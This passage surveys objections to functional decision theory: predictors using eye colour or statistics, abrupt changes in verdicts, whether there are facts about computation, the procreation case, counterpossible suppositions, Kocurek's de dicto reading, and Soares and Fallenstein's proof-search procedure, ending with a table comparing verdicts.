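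D worried about a connection of that kind. If the autopilot supposes that it gives a different command now, and therefore that it gave a different one a moment ago, its supposition contradicts its instruments. D thought this would lead the autopilot to crash the plane. Schwarz didn't see why, since people often reason from suppositions they know to be false. Even so, a theory of similarity would need to connect an autopilot with its neighbours but not with its own past, and it isn't obvious what standard would do that.

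### A predictor who goes by eye colour

Levinstein and Soares describe a predictor whose forecast does not depend on the agent's decision function. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. An FDT agent with blue eyes who knows this takes both boxes. The predictor has left the opaque box empty because her eyes are blue, and the output of her decision function does not affect their colour.

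If she knows her eye colour, CDT and EDT agents in her position agree with her. They know the box is empty, so they would get $1,000 by two-boxing and nothing by one-boxing.

EDT and FDT disagree if the agent doesn't know her eye colour. Suppose half the population has blue eyes and half has brown, and 99% of brown-eyed people take one box. The predictor fills the box for people with brown eyes, and is right 99% of the time. An EDT agent treats one-boxing as evidence that her eyes are brown, so she values it at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. An FDT agent thinks she has an even chance of having brown eyes whatever she does. She values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000, so she takes both boxes.

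This predictor fits the usual description of Newcomb's problem, with the same 99% record for both one-boxers and two-boxers. Someone who knows only the record can't tell whether FDT's graph for Newcomb's problem is the right one. But at the usual stakes, she should still take one box unless she is almost certain that the predictor uses something like eye colour.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes in a note that FDT needs a more general account of when a prediction depends on an agent's algorithm, but adds that the agent can partly infer such dependencies from her conditional probabilities. The eye-colour case shows how this could work. Once she knows that her eyes are blue, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so she has no reason to draw an arrow between them. But if she doesn't know her eye colour, her choice and the prediction remain correlated, just as they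 would if the predictor had modelled her. She can't tell from these probabilities whether the correlation comes from her decision function or from some other trait she hasn't noticed.

### Death's appointment book

Levinstein and Soares claim that if Death is reliable, the decision he records in his appointment book depends on the output of the agent's algorithm, whatever method he uses. This would hold even though he doesn't run a copy of the agent either.

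This can't be right as it stands, because the eye-colour predictor is reliable too. One difference is that it is wrong about every blue-eyed person who takes one box, while Death's book is right about both people who stay and people who flee, whatever else they have in common. An agent could therefore ask whether the predictor has been right about people who share all the traits she knows she has but chose differently.

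That test would expose the eye-colour predictor only if she knew her own eye colour. To rule out hidden traits, she has to know something about how the book's compiler made the forecasts, which the story doesn't explain. A perfect record does help her, though, because it is hard to think of a trait like eye colour that would match everyone's choices, including those of people who change their minds at the last minute. If the book is right about all of them, the best explanation is probably that its compiler somehow had access to how they decide. That is a reasonable argument for the arrow, but it rests on an inference about the compiler's method, and it becomes much weaker if the book is right only 90% of the time.

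### Predictors who use statistics

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that most realistic predictors are more like the one who looks at eye colour. A predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. It might know how the agent has behaved in the past, or have painted the transparent box green because green is her favourite colour and she will find it hard to leave behind. None of these predictors runs her algorithm. If FDT treats their forecasts as mere correlations, it recommends two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason to accept FDT. If FDT instead treats the forecasts as depending on her decision, its supporters need to explain why they do, and MacAskill says that without such an explanation FDT is more "a promissory note" than a decision theory.

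Several readers answered that two-boxing is right against a predictor who looks only at nationality. An Englishman knows that the box is empty, and taking it alone won't make him Scottish. One of them pointed out that an EDT agent who knows this would take both boxes too. Another, who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* and works at MIRI, thought the agent should ask whether the predictor uses features that her decision controls. MacAskill had anticipated this kind of reply, and he thinks it gives up much of FDT's motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation or used another method.

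But his examples don't all have the same answer. If the agent's past behaviour includes earlier encounters with the same two boxes, her record is a sample of what her decision function outputs, so a forecast based on it arguably does depend on that function. For the green box, the answer depends on whether the colour is a consideration she weighs or a temptation that bypasses her reasoning.

Even national statistics might depend on an agent's decision function. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski imagines a Scottish agent who takes both boxes, and supposes that a fairy tale 10% of Scots grew up with has something to do with why. If she supposes that she takes one box, perhaps she should suppose that those 10% do too. Demski thinks this may not be enough to change the forecast.

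Whether it is enough depends on how the predictor uses the statistics. Suppose the predictor fills every Scot's box if most Scots take one box. If 70% of the other Scots take one box, the overall share who do is 63% when the agent's group takes both boxes and 73% when it takes one. Her box is full either way, so she should take both. But suppose the predictor instead fills each Scot's box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who take one box. Her function's output then changes the chance of a full box by 10 percentage points, which is worth $100,000, so she should take one box and give up the $1,000. This holds as long as more than 0.1% of Scots decide as she does. To apply FDT, she would need to know how many Scots share her decision procedure, and a theory of functional similarity would have to specify what counts as sharing it.

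Demski also mentions a reply from Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, that CDT also takes its causal graph as given. He acknowledges that a method for learning causes may seem easier to find, but he doubts this would be true for a robot that repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. The robot might find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than that the two programs run on separate computers and don't affect each other. Existing methods for finding causes might then produce the kind of arrows FDT needs, though Demski admits this would be by "unprincipled accident". This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks CDT's graphs are always easy to draw, but it doesn't provide the missing rule.

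### Small changes in the predictor

MacAskill also objects that what FDT recommends can change abruptly after a trivial change in how the predictor works. He imagines a physical process, like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, that makes people inclined to take one box and also puts money in the opaque box. Under FDT, this correlation is a mere regularity, so the agent should take both boxes. He then changes the case so that the process no longer fills the box directly. Instead, someone examines the process, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and puts the money in. MacAskill expects FDT's supporters to say that the agent should now take one box, and he thinks it arbitrary that adding this person should matter so much.

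One can also imagine a series of cases in which the person understands less and less of what they are doing, or the process gradually becomes more like a predictor. FDT's advice must switch from one act to the other at some point in the series. MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny physical difference could determine which act is rational.

The reader from MIRI denied that adding a person has to change the graph. If the process doesn't depend on the agent's decision, neither does the other person's reading of it, so the agent should take both boxes in both versions. This is right if the person only checks whether the process is present. But if the person also works out what someone with the agent's beliefs and goals would decide, the forecast depends on the agent's decision function, and there is a real difference between the versions.

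Several readers replied to the complaint about abrupt changes that any theory that picks the best option will sometimes switch suddenly. A guest who wants the cheaper of two hotels, for example, will change her booking when a one-cent increase makes her first choice the more expensive one. Demski gives an example in which a coin determines which of two causal structures the agent faces, and a tiny change in the coin's bias can change what CDT recommends.

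These comparisons answer only part of the objection. When the guest switches hotels, the two prices are almost equal, so picking the wrong one costs her hardly anything. But if dependence is all or nothing, a tiny physical change could take one-boxing from costing the agent $1,000 to earning her $979,000.

The gap disappears if she is uncertain whether the prediction depends on her function and weights the graphs by her confidence in each. Her confidence in this dependence can rise gradually as the process comes to look more like a predictor. She switches to one-boxing when that confidence reaches about 0.1%, where the two options are worth the same to her.

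MacAskill could reply by describing an agent who knows every physical detail of the process. She might still not know where dependence begins, but only if there is a fact about where it begins. A theory on which dependence comes in degrees would avoid the problem, because a slight change in the process would only slightly change what she supposes about the box. Levinstein and Soares seem to want such a theory when they say that an imperfect approximation should still vary with the agent, but they don't have one.

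### Whether there is a fact about what a system computes

MacAskill's other objection is that there may be no fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one except that it displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign means the same thing abroad, the foreign machine computes the sum and then negates it, so the two machines run different algorithms. If people there use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that nothing about the machines themselves settles which description is correct. If so, there would be no fact about whether a predictor who simulates the agent is running her algorithm, and therefore no fact about whether FDT recommends that she take one box.

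A reader replied that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each state of one corresponds to a state of the other in a way that preserves how they work. Then it doesn't matter whether we call the algorithms the same. If the agent's simulation thinks in French, she can compare the case where she outputs "one box" and it outputs *une boîte* with the case where she outputs "two boxes" and it outputs *deux boîtes*. The simulation may be faster than she is or use more electricity, but these differences don't affect how much money is in the box.

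This answers the example well. FDT requires only that both displays would show something different if the sum were different, not that they look alike. This is true of the foreign calculator however we interpret its minus sign, and anyone who knows the convention can work out either display from the other.

The harder part of MacAskill's objection is that isomorphisms may be too easy to find. On most accounts of computation, a physical system runs an algorithm if its physical states correspond to the algorithm's states, and a complicated system has many states that could be matched in this way. Part of the US economy might correspond to FDT's algorithm. When the agent supposes that the algorithm gives a different output, she would then have to suppose that the economy changes too, which could change her expected utility for reasons unrelated to the boxes.

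One could try to exclude such correspondences by requiring that a correspondence help predict the agent's decision. Someone who knows what a simulation of the agent did can tell what she will do without repeating her reasoning. A contrived correspondence with the economy doesn't help, because one would have to work out her decision first to know which economic states to match with it. This requirement seems sensible, but an exact definition would have to say how much of the reasoning one may still need to do when using a correspondence, and the answer could again be a matter of degree.

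Demski agrees that a successful account must not connect the agent with the economy, and he considers this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. But he thinks we need facts about computation anyway. Many people believe that whether an organism is suffering depends on what computations are going on in it, and that belief requires a fact about which computations those are. He also points out that Bayesians already accept a lot of indeterminacy in an agent's starting probabilities, though he grants that adding more makes things worse. Neither point will persuade someone who, like MacAskill, thinks there are only physical processes and our interpretations of them.

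### Procreation

Schwarz describes a case in which FDT's rule about dependence seems to make an agent's life worse. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is certain that they would make him miserable, but he would much rather live miserably than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there is a significant chance that his father would have had none and the man would never have been born. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, whereas a CDT agent would have none and be happier.

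Suppose he values a life without children at 100, a life with them at 80, and not existing at 0. Let *r* be the probability that his father's choice depended on the same output as his own, and suppose that otherwise he would have been born whatever he decides. Setting his decision node to "children" is worth 80, and setting it to "none" is worth 100(1 − *r*), so he has children if *r* is above 20%.

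The calculation has the same form as in Parfit's hitchhiker. The father's choice corresponds to the rescue, and the son's later loss of happiness corresponds to the payment. As in the hitchhiker problem, FDT reaches its verdict only if the son does not condition on something he knows, in this case that he exists. Someone who pays the driver for FDT's reasons therefore needs to explain how the father differs from the driver in order to reject the verdict here.

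Three of Schwarz's readers offered explanations. One of them, artifax, argued in 2019 that the case leads to an infinite regress. The father had children for the same reason as the son, so he must have believed the same about the grandfather, and so on. But at some point there was an ancestor whose own father hadn't faced the same choice. That ancestor had no reason to have children, so none of his descendants exist. Schwarz replied that he hadn't meant the choices to match with certainty, so nothing in the case is impossible.

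James similarly argued in a 2022 comment that the father's existence didn't depend on the choice in the way the son's does, so an FDT father would have chosen not to have children. If he did have them, his decision must have differed from his son's, and any such difference breaks the link between their choices. Schwarz answered that the son only has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. He said he was willing to be corrected by a proper application of FDT, but not by "hand-wavy remarks about entanglement".

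The regress can stop without a contradiction. FDT's function takes the agent's beliefs as input, so an ancestor who wrongly believed that his father had followed FDT in the same situation would have had children. His son could then hold the same belief, and it would be true. Only that first ancestor needs to be mistaken, and all his descendants can have accurate beliefs, as Yudkowsky and Soares require of a fair problem. Each descendant can also run the same function on the same input as his father.

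In real life, though, a father and son would rarely have the same beliefs, goals and evidence. James may be right that a realistic father's decision would have been too different to count. But FDT has no rule for how similar the two decisions must be, so its supporters can't yet show that the son should put *r* below 20%.

In the remaining reply, from January 2022, a reader argues that the case compares the theories unfairly, because a CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, while an FDT agent chooses between a bad life and none. Schwarz's description is open to this complaint, because the father follows FDT even when the son follows CDT. If each son's father had used his son's theory, a CDT father would have had no children, and there would be no CDT son to compare with the miserable FDT one. Schwarz could answer that the living son can no longer lose his existence by deciding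 not to have children. This would repeat the disagreement about the hitchhiker, except that the two sides agree less about whether the arrow belongs in the graph.

### Whether FDT gives any advice

In June 2026, critics were still calling FDT vague, now in a stronger form. Beyond objecting that FDT gives implausible advice in odd cases, they argued that it hardly ever gives any advice. A predictor almost never runs exactly the agent's algorithm, so to find out what FDT recommends, the agent has to ask whether the predictor's algorithm would have given a different output if hers had, even though both outputs are mathematically fixed. The critics think this question has no answer, and that FDT therefore gives no verdict even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor simulates her exactly.

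This goes too far if it means that FDT never recommends anything. A perfect twin runs the same function on the same input, and so do the three autopilots if their sensors agree. Anyone who can make sense of the supposition will suppose that the copies change together. FDT also gives definite advice whenever someone supplies a graph, and Demski says that its vagueness was partly deliberate, because the name was meant to cover a family of related theories. He points to problems that can be drawn as a single-player game tree, where whoever draws the tree marks which decision points the player must treat alike. The advice is then precise, but only because that person has already decided which decision points go together.

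James suggested writing each thought experiment as code, including exactly how the predictor works and how often it fails, and then checking which decision theory scores highest. This would at least prevent people from arguing about a predictor whose methods nobody has specified. The eye-colour predictor and one who simulates the agent would be different programs, and a critic could see which one FDT's graph was supposed to describe.

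Schwarz replied that someone would still have to decide what counts as a high score, and that FDT "is still only a sketch", whereas CDT and EDT have fully precise formulations. The code would specify every step the predictor takes, but the agent would still need a rule for telling whether those steps are similar enough to her own reasoning that a different decision would have led to a different forecast.

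## Supposing that a fixed function gave a different answer

FDT requires an agent to compare her options by supposing that her decision function gives each output in turn. Nobody can yet do this in general, even if they know exactly which twins and predictors share the agent's decision procedure. If the function outputs "one box" on a given input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336, so when she considers "both boxes", she is supposing something impossible. A conditional with an impossible "if" clause is called a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, whose agents only need to imagine a different physical act.

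### When every conditional is true

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of conditionals around 1970. To evaluate "if she had missed the train, she would have been late", we consider the possible worlds where she misses the train and that are otherwise most like the actual world. The conditional is true if she is late in those worlds. If the "if" clause is impossible, it holds in no possible world, so there are no counterexamples and the conditional counts as true whatever follows "then". Philosophers still disagree about whether to accept this result. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) cites both Timothy Williamson, who defends it, and a reply to him by Francesco Berto and colleagues.

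On this account, the Newcomb calculation fails because whichever option the agent settles on, the other looks better, as happens to a CDT agent in Death in Damascus. Suppose her function in fact outputs "one box". One-boxing is then worth $990,000, as before. Two-boxing is impossible, so it is true both that box B would be full if the function output "both boxes" and that it would be empty. Each claim therefore has probability 1, and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 + $1,000 = $1,002,000. If her function in fact outputs "both boxes", one-boxing is the impossible option and is worth $1,000,000 + $0 = $1,000,000, while two-boxing is worth only $11,000.

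These totals don't measure anything, though. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff shouldn't affect a choice, but it can when the probabilities add up to 2. If we subtract $1,001,000 from each payoff, the first agent values one-boxing at −$11,000 and two-boxing at −$1,000,000, so one-boxing now looks better to her.

Schwarz reaches a similar result from the way mathematicians argue. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept "if P were true, Q would be true" whenever Q follows from P, even if Q is absurd. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. So if a function that outputs "one box" had output "both boxes", box B would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Schwarz says that FDT is "doomed" if this is how supposing works.

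*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a speculative blog post written in or after August 2025, tries to use this to FDT's advantage. Only the outputs that the function doesn't give lead to contradictions, so an agent could discard every option that leads to one and choose what is left. The post admits that this probably won't work, partly because failing to find a proof that a system is consistent doesn't show that it is inconsistent. A more basic problem is that the test would pick out the actual output of any function, including one that always takes both boxes. An observer could use it to learn what a function does, but it gives an agent who is still deciding no reason to prefer one output to another.

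### The "true" operator and the graph

Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operator called "true", which takes a sentence and updates the agent's probabilities to represent a scenario where that sentence holds. For example, she could use it to ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. (The conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two.) FDT would then be

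FDT\*(*P*, *x*) = argmaxₐ E(V ∣ true(FDT(P̲, x̲) = *a*)).

"Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" says it is unclear how to define the "true" operator. The paper instead requires the agent to have a dependence graph and replaces "true" with Pearl's intervention operator, which gives the equation it uses for FDT.

Intervening on the graph avoids the explosion of conclusions, because the agent's probabilities for the variables in the graph still add up to 1 afterward. The graph doesn't include the proof that her function outputs "one box", so nothing in it contradicts the supposition. But each arrow from the decision node represents a counterpossible, a claim about what would change if the output were different. The "true" operator was supposed to work out which of these claims to accept, but the agent must already accept them before she can calculate with the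 graph.

Schwarz doubts that the agent's probabilities would stay coherent if she considered everything she knows. When she supposes that her function outputs "both boxes", she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, because she could hardly calculate anything if she were unsure whether 0 = 1. But elementary arithmetic, together with the function's definition, may entail that the function outputs "one box". She would then be certain of some premises and certain that their logical consequence is false, which violates the laws of probability.

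This gives Schwarz another reason to doubt that Joyce's theorem covers FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say it does because FDT only adds logical constraints to CDT's causal ones, but the theorem requires probabilities to remain coherent under a supposition. A defender could meet this requirement by applying the theorem only to the variables in a small graph. That wouldn't answer Schwarz's earlier objection that FDT evaluates some acts by looking at scenarios in which they don't happen. FDT's verdicts don't depend on the theorem, but without it FDT lacks the general argument that supports maximising expected utility in CDT.

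### The function's other outputs

Schwarz also points out that we understand suppositions best when they concern a particular event at a particular time. We keep the past more or less as it was and change the event. A claim about what a function outputs isn't about any particular time or place, so this method doesn't apply. This leaves it unclear whether the agent may hold fixed the function's outputs for other problems.

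Suppose she faces a small Newcomb problem today, with $999 in box A and a possible $1,000 in box B, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Taking both boxes is worth $1,009 and taking one is worth $990, so she should take both. Tomorrow she will face the standard problem. If supposing that her function outputs "both boxes" today means supposing that it will do so tomorrow too, two-boxing today will seem to cost her $979,000 tomorrow, and she will take one box today because of what she would gain in a different problem.

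FDT's graph prevents this by giving each input its own decision node, so she can change one output and leave the others alone. But this separation is a stipulation that advocates of FDT may not always want. For instance, Levinstein and Soares's preferred graph for Psychopath Button is easiest to justify if a function that outputs "press" would also give callous outputs elsewhere.

### Reasoning about conjectures

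Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also only needs to know how things like a predictor's forecast would differ if her function had a different output, rather than how to evaluate every counterpossible. People are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them and at thinking through the implications.

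The comparison holds for an agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will do. A mathematician who supposes that the conjecture is false doesn't know whether it is true, so her supposition may be correct, and she only has to reason under uncertainty. An agent who is still deliberating is in much the same position, because for all she knows her function will output "both boxes".

An FDT agent who understands Newcomb's problem can foresee that she will take one box, but she still has to evaluate taking both. Her position is like that of mathematicians considering what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, even though Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. They can say that a curve with certain unusual properties would exist, but they can also prove that no such curve exists. The conditional is informative only if they leave that proof out of their reasoning, and an FDT agent would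 need a rule for what to leave out.

The appeal to human ability has a similar weakness. It shows that people have some way of answering such questions, but two-boxers also think about predictors and reach a different answer about the box.

*Operationalizing FDT*, an Alignment Forum post, tries to give the agent the mathematician's ignorance by letting her forget what she knows. The post points out that in a causal graph, everything downstream of a CDT agent's act lies in her future, so she can't have observed it yet. But in FDT's graph, a hitchhiker who has reached town has already observed something downstream of her decision node. A definition of intervention for such graphs therefore has to specify whether she keeps that observation or forgets it. The post concludes that she must forget it if she is to pay the driver without having committed to it beforehand.

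The post also proposes a way to find the arrows. Statisticians can learn a lot about causes by checking which variables stop being informative about each other once others are known. The same method might reveal which logical facts depend on which, if the agent has probabilities for them. Once she knows the facts, however, she has no correlations left to measure, so she would need probabilities from before she knew them. These could be the earlier probabilities of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it computes. The post also considers treating two facts as related if a proof of one would help prove the other.

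If this worked, considering "both boxes" would be much like considering an unproved conjecture. But someone would have to decide how much the agent should forget, so that she no longer knows her function's output but still knows that the predictor modelled her. The post's best formulation still relies on intuition at one step.

### Supposing that one had a different function

People could have had different decision procedures, so an agent might avoid impossible suppositions by asking "What if I made my decisions using another function?" Yudkowsky and Soares call this variant FDT′. The agent goes through a list of other functions, works out how well she would do with each, and imitates the best.

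They argue that imagining a different function doesn't help the agent in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has modelled the function she actually has. If she imagines having a different function while the predictor's forecast stays the same, the contents of box B stay the same too, so any function that takes both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead. To favour one-boxing, she must also imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts as if it behaved like the new one. She is then back to asking what would be true if her actual function gave a different output.

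This reply seems too quick if the predictor examined her in person. If she had run a different function, the predictor would have found that one and based its forecast on it, so she can expect the forecast to change for ordinary causal reasons. The reply is stronger for a twin in another room, who could still have run the old function even if she had run a different one.

Schwarz suggests supposing something similar, that "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This is possible for any available act, since some possible agents, whether or not they follow FDT, would choose it. Yudkowsky and Soares instead assume that an FDT agent is certain that she follows FDT and remains certain of it in every hypothetical. Schwarz guesses that they have a reason for this but says they don't give it.

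His supposition also gives a more appealing answer in his Procreation case, where FDT tells a man to have children, even though they will make him miserable, because his father faced the same choice. If the son were the kind of man who has no children, his father could still have been the kind who does, so the son can suppose that he remains childless without also supposing that he was never born. But the same reasoning undermines the case for cooperating with a twin. If the agent were the kind who defects, her twin could still be the kind who cooperates. To keep the link between the twins, FDT's advocates need a supposition that covers everyone who runs the same function, and that may include the father.

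### Kocurek's two readings

Kocurek develops the idea of a possible supposition in more detail. He accepts CDT but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. He claims that FDT needs counterpossibles only under a strong assumption that human agents rarely satisfy. He claims the problem is solvable even then, though he leaves open which solution is best.

His first claim relies on an ambiguity in phrases like "the agent's decision function". For example, "the number of planets could have been nine" is true if it means that there could have been another planet (the *de dicto* reading), but false if it means that the number eight, which is the actual number of planets, could have been nine (the *de re* reading). Similarly, "if the agent's decision function output 'both boxes'" involves something impossible only if it is about the particular function she actually has, rather than whatever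 function she would have had in that case.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Levinstein use the second reading. Kocurek thinks the first is enough to give the verdicts they want in Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus and the smoking lesion. If the agent in Newcomb's problem had a function that output "both boxes", the predictor would probably have foreseen it. Similarly, if the agent in Death in Damascus had a function that output "flee", Death's book would have listed Aleppo. But in the smoking lesion, the agent's function doesn't explain why she was born with a lesion, so a different output wouldn't change her chance of having one.

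He also thinks the first reading suits people better, because few people know which function describes how they decide. Supposing that one particular function gave a different output doesn't help someone who doesn't know, because that function might not be hers. Her calculation should reflect her uncertainty about which function she has.

The two readings give the same results if the agent satisfies a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let δ name the function she actually uses, let δ̂ stand for whatever function she would be using, and let the double bar mean "on the supposition that". The condition is

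P(δ̂ = δ ∥ δ̂ outputs *a*) = P(δ̂ = δ ∥ δ outputs *a*) = 1.

On either reading, when she supposes that her function outputs *a*, she remains certain that she would be using the same function she uses now. So what she supposes is impossible whenever that function doesn't output *a*.

Kocurek gives examples of people who might meet this condition. Someone might learn her decision function through years of therapy or invasive brain scans, and a decision theorist might be so convinced by a theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended. An artificial agent that can read its own source code is a more realistic case. FDT's developers had such agents in mind from the start. They often discuss what FDT outputs, which suggests they assume an agent who knows she runs FDT.

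The first reading doesn't clearly lead to cooperation between twins, for the same reason that Schwarz's supposition doesn't. Kocurek doesn't discuss the twin case. The first reading also leaves open which other function the agent would have had. Many functions output two-boxing in Newcomb's problem but differ everywhere else, so the question of what happens to the other outputs returns.

### Reinterpreting the supposition

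For agents who do know their function, Kocurek points to three families of theories about counterpossibles. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the standard account, so that not everything has to be true in the nearest world where the function outputs "both boxes". Others extend causal graphs to cover facts that couldn't have been different, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares do. Kocurek favours treating a counterpossible as a change in how we interpret the words of the supposition.

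Kocurek uses this approach to answer Schwarz's worry about coherence. If an agent supposes that A and not-A are both true, it seems she must give each probability 1, but the laws of probability require the two probabilities to add up to 1. He replies that "not" can mean different things to the agent and to the theorist describing her. For example, some logicians don't accept that every statement is either true or false. Such a logician may be less than certain of "A or not-A" in her own sense of "not", while a theorist who uses "not" in the classical sense still gives it probability 1. Likewise, an agent can suppose a contradiction in her own terms while the theorist represents her with coherent probabilities.

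This answers the charge that her probabilities must be incoherent, but not Schwarz's other objection, about Joyce's theorem. It also suggests how she could find out which counterpossibles are true. She considers possible worlds, paired with reinterpretations of her words, that would make the "if" clause true, and checks whether the "then" clause is also true. Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak showed that for a simple language of conditionals this approach gives the same logic as impossible worlds.

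*Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists several ways to interpret the supposition that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, and the difficulty is choosing among them. The plus sign could stand for subtraction, or for an operation that matches addition except on these two numbers. The numeral "1048" could refer to a different number, or the two sides of the equation could use different bases. Each interpretation has different consequences for the rest of arithmetic.

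An FDT agent has the same difficulty in Newcomb's problem. She could make "my function outputs 'both boxes'" true by letting "my function" refer to a different function, without changing what she means by "the function the predictor modelled". The forecast would then stay the same, and taking both boxes would be worth $1,000 more. She gets FDT's answer only if she reinterprets both phrases together. Kocurek says context determines which interpretations are reasonable, but acknowledges that this isn't a complete theory.

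He also suggests that no single graph or measure of similarity between worlds will suit every problem, and that artificial agents might learn which ones earn the most utility in typical situations. This could work as engineering, but someone would first have to decide how to measure an agent's success, and defenders of CDT and FDT already disagree about that.

### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that represents the agent and her environment as computer programs instead of using graphs. It is an attempt to formalise Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. A() outputs the agent's policy, and E() outputs the result for her. If the environment contains a twin or a predictor who simulates her, E() runs A() there too. Nobody has to mark the copies in advance, because any proof about what E() outputs has to trace how it uses A().

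The procedure has four steps.

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, take each policy in turn and look for a proof that if A() outputs this policy, E() outputs this outcome. The proof must use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers.
3. Return the first policy that has such a proof.
4. If no policy has one, repeat the search with the next outcome. If every outcome fails, return the policy that comes first in alphabetical order.

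In retro blackmail, a researcher uses an agent's original source code to predict whether it will give in to a threat. The agent's best outcome is losing nothing. The procedure finds a proof that refusing leads to this outcome, because the researcher's copy of the agent would refuse too. It finds no such proof for paying, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. The agent therefore refuses.

The conditionals in these proofs are true whenever the "if" clause is false, so false suppositions cause errors here too. Suppose "High", "Med" and "Low" lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and we use the procedure to find the best policy for a program that always outputs "Low". Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't output "Med", and therefore that if it did, the outcome would be worth 3. If the procedure checks "Med" before "High", it wrongly returns "Med".

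Soares and Fallenstein explain that this can't happen when the procedure is choosing its own output. If it returned "Med" because of a proof that it doesn't return "Med", there would be a proof in arithmetic of something false. But they still think the failure with the simpler program is a reason to doubt that logical implication is the right way to understand "what would happen if".

A program that uses proofs differently can be misled about its own choice. In what researchers call the five-and-ten problem, a program can take $5 or $10. It first looks for a proof of the claim that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing, and if it finds one, it takes the $5. If there is such a proof, the program doesn't take the $10, so "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true simply because its "if" clause is false. One can therefore prove in arithmetic, from the program's code,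 that the claim is true if it has a proof. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, any claim for which one can prove this does have a proof, so the program finds one and takes the $5.

The procedure that Soares and Fallenstein describe avoids this problem because it acts only on proofs that an option leads to a good outcome. Once it takes the option, the "if" clause is true, so the outcome must follow. The misled program acts on a proof that the $10 is worthless, so it never takes the $10, and nothing shows that the proof was misleading.

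Another limitation is that the procedure needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, which no computer can do in general. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not build a practical program. A more serious limitation is that chance usually makes the outcome unprovable. If a Newcomb predictor is right only 99% of the time, neither act has a provable payoff. The procedure would then fall back on alphabetical order and choose "both boxes" over "one box". E() could output an average payoff instead, but someone would have to specify how the chances depend on A().

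Even when every policy has a provable outcome, the result can be strange. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a human and an agent that can simulate him each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human knows the agent will predict him, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so being the better predictor leaves it worse off.

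Soares and Fallenstein also consider a version that calculates expected utility by conditioning on A() giving each output. But an output that A() doesn't give has probability zero, so conditioning on it brings back difficulties they had found in EDT. They would need to know which laws of logic fail when a fixed program gives a different output, and they aren't sure the question is meaningful.

### Which verdicts each proposal gives

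The table applies three of the proposals to the twin prisoner's dilemma and the five standard problems. The middle column uses Kocurek's *de dicto* reading, and Schwarz's supposition about kinds of agent gives the same results. Kocurek claims verdicts only for Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus, and Soares and Fallenstein run the proof search only on retro blackmail.

| Problem | Dependence graph | Whatever function she has | Proof search with a perfect predictor or twin |
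|---|---|---|---|
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Unclear | Cooperate |
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | Take one box | Take one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Smoke | No proof, because cancer is a matter of chance |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Refuse, or a tie | No proof, unless E() specifies whether there are termites |
| Death in Damascus | Stay | Stay | Stay |

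In the middle column, the hitchhiker pays because the supposition overrides her observation that she is in town. Kocurek describes the same reasoning for the transparent boxes and finds the verdict there counterintuitive.

In XOR blackmail, a function that pays and one that refuses can tie. An agent who is certain that she will refuse can infer that her house has termites, so she would lose $1,000,000 whichever function she had. If she assigns any positive probability to having a function that pays, refusing is better.

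*Operationalizing FDT* gets the hitchhiker to pay if she forgets that she is in town, but it takes no position on the smoking lesion, which it calls extremely confusing. It also raises a version of XOR blackmail with no letter to forget. Early in life, before she has heard of updateless reasoning, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. Her death doesn't depend on whether she burns the money. The post suggests several resolutions, including rejecting the example if it turns out to be logically impossible.

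*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* takes a "retreat and declare victory" approach, ignoring counterpossibles entirely and using a practical notion of when two algorithms are equivalent. This suits an agent who faces an exact copy of herself, since she can compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. But if she already knows that both will cooperate, she still has to explain why mutual defection is worth considering.
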